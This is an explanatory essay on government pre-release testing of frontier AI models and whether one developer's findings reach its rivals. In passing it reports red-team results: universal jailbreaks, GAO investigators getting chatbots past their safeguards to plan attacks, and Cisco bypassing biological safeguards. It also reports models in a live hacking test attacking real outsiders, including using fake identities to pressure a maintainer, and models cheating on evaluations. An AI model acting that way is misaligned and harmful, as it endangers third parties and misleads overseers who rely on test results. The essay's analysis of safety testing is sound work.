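# Confidential government test results on AI models, and what other developers fail to learn from them

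## What government testers do and what they find

Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. They report many of the results only to the company that built the model. It is unclear how much this keeps other companies from correcting their own risk estimates, and what kind of sharing, if any, would help.

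Suppose developer A lets an institute test a model that A plans to release in a month. The testers place the model in a simulated company network and let it work for much longer than A's own staff had allowed. It breaks in and takes over the whole network without human help, which no earlier model has managed. The testers tell A, and A adds filters against hacking requests and delays the release by three weeks. Meanwhile, developer B is ten days from releasing a model of similar size and training. B's staff ran the same sort of test as A's staff, stopped it just as early, and concluded that their model could not take over a network. Nobody tells B about A's result, and B releases its model on schedule.

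In this invented case, B's model may lack the ability, B may be about to discover it some other way, or B may be determined to release its model regardless of what it learns. But the testers had a finding, meaning a test result that could change someone's estimate of a model's risk, and only A, the tested developer, received it.

### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (also AISI) in February 2025. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had studied over 30 frontier systems. It has no power to stop a release. In an early outline of its approach, the institute described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator, said it does not aim to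 declare any system safe, and left release decisions to the companies (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. In August 2026 the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*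 (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The centre nonetheless has agreements with most of the leading American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under revised terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

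Developers give this access by choice. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the British AI minister had defended the voluntary system in August but had not ruled out legislation.

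Companies agree to government testing partly because governments have expertise they lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) cites governments' knowledge of national security, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that outside experts catch problems the company might miss, and that their involvement builds trust. It reports that CAISI's experts found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and combined them with another trick into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These are companies' own accounts of partnerships they were keen to advertise, but the repairs they describe are specific enough to take seriously. Companies also have a political motive. OpenAI's *Advancing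 AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal testing, led by a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime, in which a company facing a growing number of state laws has an obvious interest.

### From access to report

A pre-deployment test examines a model before its public release, and its main constraint is time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes how the institute's testers try to work within the time they have, though parts of the approach were still only planned when it was written.

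Testers do much of their work before they get access to the model. They write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior staff and outside advisers review them, so that testing can start as soon as the developer opens access. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see any data.

The developer then provides the model. AISI wants both the version meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, that are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, because a refusal hides what the model could do if someone got past it. The testers also ask to talk to the developer's own evaluation staff and to see the results of internal tests, so they can calibrate their own tests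 against them. Inside the institute, each company and each pre-deployment exercise has a code name, and only people on a named list can see the material.

Testing then proceeds in tiers. Automated question sets and tasks come first because they take only a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in a worrying ability, the testers spend another week or two on manual work: adjusting prompts and tools to improve the model's performance, devising new attacks, and reading individual transcripts. If the jump is large, specialists do several weeks of work, which can include studies of how much the model helps real people with a task. At every tier the testers need a baseline, either human performance or that of an existing model, because they can learn little about risk from a raw score alone.

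British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In the American institute's set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model, and it was the only model to solve three of the cryptography problems. The British institute used a different set of 47 challenges, and o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, against 46% for the best comparison model. These mixed results are a reason not to rely too heavily on a single score. The version tested also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to build workarounds. Both institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and called them preliminary because they had little time for testing.

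Some of this work has since become more continuous. According to OpenAI, its engineers and AISI's testers met about once a week from May 2025 through two product launches. The testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again.

### Four kinds of finding

Test results can change an estimate of risk in different ways, and it helps to keep four kinds of finding apart.

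A capability finding describes what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. One of them would take a human expert around 20 hours. In 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's ranges. The version AISI tested before deployment had done less well. A capability finding therefore applies to a particular version of a model and can go out of date within weeks.

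Other findings concern how easily someone can get around the safeguards a developer has put on a model's abilities. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says its testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. The effort required varies: for two models released six months apart, the testers needed 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to get past the biological safeguards of one, and more than seven hours and a new attack for the other. Since every system tested had a universal jailbreak, the method and the effort it took are probably more useful to know than the fact that one exists. Findings also depend on the testers' access. OpenAI gave AISI details of its safeguards that no real attacker would have and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so some of the weaknesses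 AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to reach.

Models can also behave in unwanted ways when nobody is trying to misuse them. The clearest example happened at AISI itself. In July 2026, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that models took against real people and organisations outside the test, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

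The counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are not reliable as rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and files that later agents picked up. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has since moved to more controlled conditions, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

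Finally, testers sometimes learn about testing itself. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), varied how much computing a model could use on each task, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It measured ability as the time a human expert would need for hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best current models reached roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. A test using only the smaller limit, as AISI's earlier work did, would have put the same models' ability at about a seventh of the larger figure. Newer models also gained more from the extra computing than older ones did, so the error from using a small limit grows as models improve.

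Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Findings about models are often also lessons about testing, as this one is. In the invented case, A's result shows both that the model can take over a network and that a test that stops early will miss this.

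### The argument in five premises

Lost learning is how much a finding would have improved other developers' risk estimates and decisions if they had received it in time. In the invented case, it is whatever B would have estimated or done better with A's result, which could be nothing. A common input is a finding that all developers facing a similar decision receive in usable form before they decide, each knowing that the others have it too. A's result would not be a common input if B heard of it a week after B released its own model, heard only that "a model" had done something alarming, or did not know whether a third developer about to release a model had the result.

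The case for treating more findings as common inputs rests on five premises:

1. Findings go mainly to the tested developer.
2. Findings about one developer's model carry information about the models of others.
3. Other developers do not get that information in some other way.
4. They would decide differently if they had it.
5. The gain from sharing exceeds the cost.

The argument needs all of these premises, and each is a matter of degree. They may also hold for some kinds of finding and not others. Sharing a flaw in how one company set up its filters is different from sharing a discovery that everyone's tests stop too early. Someone could also accept that a lot of learning is lost and still favour confidentiality, if sharing led developers to withdraw access that they give voluntarily. The next sections take the premises in turn, beginning with the rules on who is told, and then examine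 particular ways of sharing.

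## Who is told the results

Premise 1 is that findings go mainly to the tested developer. A government can choose how widely to share a finding. It can classify the result, so that only people with a security clearance may see it. It can report to the tested developer alone, as the testers did in the invented case of A and B. It can pass the result to other governments, or brief several developers in confidence. It can also publish a report that names the model, which is the widest form of disclosure.

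Telling more recipients about a test result does not always help other developers learn from it, because the recipients may not include any of those developers. If the American government tells the British government about developer A's model, developer B is no better off unless the British publish something or test B's model with A's result in mind. A classified briefing, by contrast, could reach cleared staff at several companies in one afternoon.

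The tested developer can also publish the findings. Developers release system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and these can include a government's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The article suggests that the British are better at this work. That may be right, but CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies could not mention or preferred not to. OpenAI did publicise the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

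### The American agreements

The texts of the 2024 and May 2026 agreements are not public, and the government's announcements only outline them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The recipients were therefore the tested developer and an allied government. The announcement did not mention passing one company's results to the other.

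The announcement of the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is a little more specific. According to NIST, the agreements "support information-sharing, driving voluntary product improvements", and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. A company and its testers can achieve both aims without telling anyone else, although "information-sharing" could include sharing among developers. The agreements widen access within government by allowing testing in classified environments and by letting evaluators from across the government take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes. Transformer reports that CAISI and AISI also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing.

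According to the announcement, CAISI will be industry's main contact for testing, joint research and "best practice development". Best practices are normally meant for more than one company, so CAISI could, for example, learn from A's model that short tests miss abilities and then recommend longer tests to everyone without mentioning A. It is unknown whether the agreements allow this. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements that same month, without explanation.

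### Executive Order 14409

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second American channel on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions cover only hacking abilities. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmarking process and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early.

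The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This would allow the NSA to tell B about A's model but does not require it to. The order does not define what is appropriate or make clear who decides. Its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter discussed below, reads this as a power to decide when to share. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold, which the previous sentence directs the agencies to "determine".

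Another passage subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, nondisclosure, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. In context, these protect the developer's model while the government has it, and they do not mention test results. But the government can often get a finding only through that access, and a company's lawyers would probably want the finding protected too. If the framework protects it, the agencies might need A's consent before sharing anything with B. The order leaves that question to the framework.

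If the tasks and the threshold are classified, even a tested developer may learn that its model is covered without learning exactly what the model did to qualify.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped the assessment reports in June. The exact terms of the instruction are not public.

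Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House's director of science policy on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI publish as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and the whole research community. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for an explanation by 1 September of why the administration had blocked CAISI's model reports, removed documents about the testing agreements and, according to press reports, ousted two CAISI directors.

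Both men were interested in publication largely for what it reveals about China. Budd's examples were CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Khanna complained that recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Neither asked whether Anthropic hears what CAISI finds in OpenAI's models. Budd came closest when he said that CAISI's research strengthens American developers of models and benchmarks.

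### What CAISI has published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only seven published reports on named models are known, including those of its predecessor. Two of the seven cover American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both are joint British and American reports from late 2024.

The other five concern Chinese models. NIST announced the first, on three DeepSeek models, in September 2025. CAISI has also evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On 1 May 2026 it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was public by mid-July. That same month, CAISI and AISI jointly reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

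This list may miss a report or two, and dividing seven by 40 would not give a meaningful rate because it is unclear what CAISI counts as one evaluation. The first DeepSeek report, for example, compared seven models on 19 benchmarks. Still, reports on Chinese models clearly outnumber those on American ones.

The Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors and needed no access agreement with DeepSeek. The administration's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. American developers give CAISI access to their unreleased models voluntarily and can stop doing so.

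A report on a Chinese model is unlikely to give a leading American developer early warning of a dangerous new ability. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report estimates that the best American models tend to be roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so such an ability will usually appear first in an American model, and public reports on American models are missing. Other developers can still learn about testing methods from the reports on Chinese models. For a set of hacking challenges, the DeepSeek V4 Pro report gives the software, the settings and the computing budget, which was one million tokens by a weighted count. Anyone who knows AISI's results on token limits can see that this budget might have made the scores too low.

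These reports include American models as comparisons. The first DeepSeek report included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. For the Kimi K3 report, the testers ran closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. So the agreements, or consent given case by case, evidently let the testers publish some results they got through privileged access, at least for models already on the market.

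The Kimi K3 report appeared after the June instruction, so the pause was not complete. The centre has also released work not tied to a single model. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a December write-up on how models cheat in tests, which is useful to anyone who runs such tests. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve harmful purposes. This finding about safeguards covers many companies' models and is public, though it came through a private partner.

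By November, the centre's independence was also in doubt. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. If the critics are right, a softened report could leave other developers worse off than no report, because they might take it as reassurance.

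### The unpublished framework and the records suit

EO 14409's framework might answer many of these questions, since it was supposed to spell out the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms that the order had left open. But only some companies have seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Forlini (2026) similarly reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know them.

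Both the rules and the results of the tests are confidential. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". A company outside the process may not know whether its own model would be covered, or whether the government would warn it about a danger in another developer's model.

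On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, requested records on the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the lawsuit that the group filed on 1 September against the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House spokesperson said that the administration would not broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

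On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order on AI security. The other 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

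The government cites national security as one of its grounds for keeping the framework secret. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but that the framework was not. The exemption for national security secrets protects only classified information, so either someone has classified the framework since then or the August account was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

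The 28 messages are probably the most informative entries. The earliest dates from 25 June, so companies were already receiving lists of approved partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that the partners are businesses that buy access to the models, but a rival developer could be among them, and it is not known whether partners receive test results with the model. Protect Democracy may not find this out even if it wins, because it asked for the framework, not test results. B could learn from the released text that the government is allowed to warn it, but still hear nothing about A's model.

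### Britain's named reports

In late 2025, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and "with AI companies". That could mean AISI told each company about its own models, or told companies about one another's. AISI's internal code names and access lists make the first reading more likely for results tied to a named model. In the Trends Report itself, AISI published a selection of mostly combined results.

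AISI published more about named models in 2026. In April it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed in July, and then the account of the 122 runs with live internet access, which Kommersant's *Politico* dates to 4 August. The runs took place in July, so other developers could read about the misbehaviour of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within about five weeks. The account also described the faulty prompt and leftover files that had contributed to the misbehaviour. These details are especially useful to other developers, who can check their own test environments for the same problems.

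AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but published its report only in late September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model at the start of the month. Any developer that made its own release decision in between had to do so without the report. AISI has not committed to reporting publicly on every model it tests. When there is no report on a model, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI found nothing worrying, found something and kept it confidential, or never had access.

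### The American request to test first

AISI's access matters even to companies whose models it never tests, because they can read what it publishes. The American government put that access at risk in September 2026, when, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

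Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said the model was available only to a group of American organisations. Business Standard notes that earlier in the year the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic therefore had reason to take a request from Washington seriously. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

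On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. A Reuters report on the story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), included no immediate comment from the president's representatives or the two companies. It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

If the request had stood, its effect on other developers would have depended largely on timing. A quick American review followed by British tests would have made little difference to them. But EO 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, and AISI's more thorough tests take several weeks. If the British had to wait for the Americans to finish, many of their tests could have run past the release date. The Americans would have had the early results, and with CAISI's reports paused, there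 would have been no regular way to make those results public.

Reuters also reported that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. Such a rule would give the government information about many companies, but it is not yet known whether the government would share any of it with other developers.

### Confidentiality in European law

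The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act of 2024 defines a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meant for the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission may also demand documents and, under certain conditions, evaluate a model itself.

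Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, other intellectual property and security interests. It does not affect their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The authorities therefore seem able to warn B about a danger found in A's model, as long as they reveal no protected information, but the article does not require them to warn other developers.

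The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each covered model, with the results of their risk assessment and a description of the safeguards. They also publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Other developers can read the summary, but it is the tested company's own account. The AI Office sees the fuller reports of several companies and could notice a problem they share, but neither the Act nor the code requires it to tell the companies.

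### What the documents leave open

No public rule in any of these regimes requires a government to tell other developers what it found in one company's model. There is also no public record of a government confidentially telling a developer what it found in a named rival's model. This supports premise 1 but does not prove it, since a confidential briefing would leave few public traces. Still, a company that does not know whether such briefings exist cannot rely on them when making release decisions.

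The most important unknown is whether a tested developer can veto the sharing of its results, and whether the veto would still apply once the testers had removed its name. It is also unknown whether A may choose to show the government's report to B, and whether the agreements limit how testers use what they learned from A when they test B's model. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because experts who have watched one model take over a network after a long run will want to give the next model just as long. B would benefit from this without hearing anything about A, but only if it submitted its model in time.

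| Regime | Recipients | Are other developers told? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements of 2024 and 2026 | Tested developer and US agencies; collaboration with AISI | The announcements do not provide for it; the terms are unpublished |
| EO 14409 | US agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The order allows it but does not require it; the framework's terms are secret |
| CAISI's public reports | Everyone | Yes, but most known reports concern Chinese models, and officials reportedly paused publication in June 2026 |
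| AISI's confidential results | British government and AI companies | Unclear; companies may hear only about their own models |
| AISI's named public reports | Everyone | Yes, for the models AISI chooses to report on, and sometimes only after release |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Authorities may issue warnings but have no specific duty to tell other developers |

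## When a finding about one model says something about another

Premise 2 is that findings about one developer's model are evidence about other developers' models. Whether this is true of a particular finding depends mostly on what caused the result. If developer A's model can take over a network because of training methods that all leading companies now use, the finding is also evidence about developer B's model, but if the ability comes from a private collection of hacking exercises that A used in training, B learns much less about its own model.

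A finding is transferable if several developers' models share its cause, which makes it relevant even to models that nobody has tested. If the cause lies in one model or its configuration, the finding is model-specific and provides little evidence about other models. Many findings are partly transferable and partly model-specific, because one test result can have several causes.

### Shared and separate causes

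Leading developers train their models on much of the same public text, and they use similar methods to make the models more capable and less willing to help with harmful tasks. They may also use the same testing software. AISI's Inspect is free to use, and *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) describes an experiment that used it to test seven models from four developers. An error in such software could distort many companies' results in the same way.

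Other causes are specific to one company, such as the filters around its model, its policy on which requests to refuse, a product's settings, or a bug. Government testers see a lot of these internal details. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models, while Anthropic gave British and American testers access to its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful exchanges. Testers with this access will find flaws in components that no other company has. So the deepest access probably produces some of the findings that are least applicable to other companies, including some that are very important to the developer being tested.

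Testers often report a finding without knowing its cause. They can narrow it down by asking the developer to change one thing about the model and then repeating the test, or by running the same test on other developers' models. If several models fail in the same way, they probably share a cause, although that cause could be a fault in the test. Tests of several companies' models side by side are therefore the best available evidence on premise 2.

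### Capabilities, and how fast rivals catch up

Of the four kinds of finding, capability findings are probably the most useful for predicting what other companies' models will do. Developers compete to sell the same abilities, and dangerous abilities often come with the ones they sell. For example, a model that is better at finding errors in software is also better at finding flaws to attack.

A rival's current model may still lack an ability found in another developer's model. Scores varied, for example, on DualChem, Scale AI's set of chemistry questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop, the roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested generally answered about 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Assuming that every developer's model matched the best would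 have meant overestimating most of them.

Rivals tend to catch up with the leading model, so a finding about that model is also a forecast of what their next models will do. In mid-2024, the AI Security Institute first saw a model beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. By the time of its Trends Report in late 2025, every frontier model it tested could do so. The slowest of these developers therefore caught up within about a year and a half at most, and some probably took much less time.

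The same report used outside data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, which is at the upper end of that range. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. The leading closed developers have similar resources and release models every few months, so they are probably closer to one another than open models are to closed ones, though the lag is likely to differ from one ability to another.

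How much a few months matter depends on the pace of progress. In 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months. At exactly that pace, the model of a developer four months behind the leader could handle tasks about 70% as long as the leader's model could, and the model of a developer eight months behind could handle tasks half as long. Faster progress would make these gaps larger.

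A company that is behind can learn a lot from a capability test of the leading model, but the leader learns little from hearing that a rival's model can do what its own already does. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so the number of companies for which a finding is relevant also grows, perhaps from two to ten within a year.

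The forecast is better for some tasks than for others. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between generations of models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks. If A's model passes one of the easy tests, B learns little about its own model, which has probably passed it too. A first success on one of the hard tasks is much more informative, but B's next model may still fail it, because A may have trained its model for that type of task and B may have different priorities.

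### Safeguards

Two results from the AI Security Institute's Trends Report show why safeguard findings are harder to apply to other models. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. However, of two systems released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Any developer can reasonably conclude that its own safeguards have a weakness, but because the effort varies so much, it has almost no idea how long an attacker would need to find it.

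The six months between the two systems may explain part of the difference, since several companies added new layers of defence in that time. But AISI also found large differences among very recent releases. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI attributes this mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it decides to protect best. Because the level of protection is largely a company's own choice, one company's choice is poor evidence about another's.

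B also cannot infer that its safeguards are strong because its model is as capable as a well-protected one. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to a set of attacks from a public competition. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Even within the same model, a finding about one topic may not apply to another. AISI's testers often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects than on biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily.

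Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggest that models from different developers share a weakness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released in November, describes how investigators tried to get Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to help plan attacks in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two of the four to a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded in some way, for example by refusing, but the investigators used common techniques to get around them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

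The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The tests therefore reflect what an ordinary customer would encounter better than tests in which a company has switched off its account bans. GAO's staff checked the information with experts and through site visits, but they did not try every step. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that the information included inaccurate maps and a proposed attack date on which no event was scheduled.

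Four successes in four attempts would be unlikely if such safeguards usually held. Even if each platform had a 50% chance of resisting, all four would fail only one time in 16. But GAO agreed with Anthropic that the testing involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, says that investigators ended each test once they had potentially workable information, or after 24 working hours without it. They therefore had one success per platform and no measure of how often attempts fail or how robust each platform was.

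OpenAI disputed part of the result and asked GAO to clarify which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT, since investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. If both OpenAI and GAO are right, a conversation can produce a useful plan even though almost every answer in it looks acceptable. Any company that tests its safeguards by grading answers one at a time could miss this problem, so it is probably the part of the GAO result that applies most to other developers. This conclusion depends, however, on OpenAI's own grading and on how much the investigators contributed.

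A test by Cisco, which sells security products for AI, also suggests that models from several companies share weaknesses. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco's researchers got past safeguards on biological weapons in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with success rates of up to 88%. Neither Cisco's result nor GAO's settles whether an attack devised against one model works unchanged on another. GAO's investigators adapted their questions to each platform's answers. A general approach carried over, but a company that hears only that a rival's safeguards failed still has to find out which version of the approach works against its own safeguards.

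DualChem offers some evidence on why safeguards might share a weakness. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when they judged a question to be high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship. The models mostly answered anyway. Scale says earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. If developers trained and tested their models against such requests, they would all have neglected ambiguous ones, which would explain the pattern. But FedScoop's account gives only the overall tendency across about 30 models, and a few may well behave better. A developer would have to look at its own model's answers to know whether it has the same weakness.

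### Unwanted behaviour

It is less obvious whether unwanted behaviour carries over from one model to another. A model might misbehave because, like other companies' models, it learned to pursue a goal at the expense of the rules, or because of some peculiarity in its own company's training. AISI's study of cheating tested five models on the same tasks, so their behaviour can be compared.

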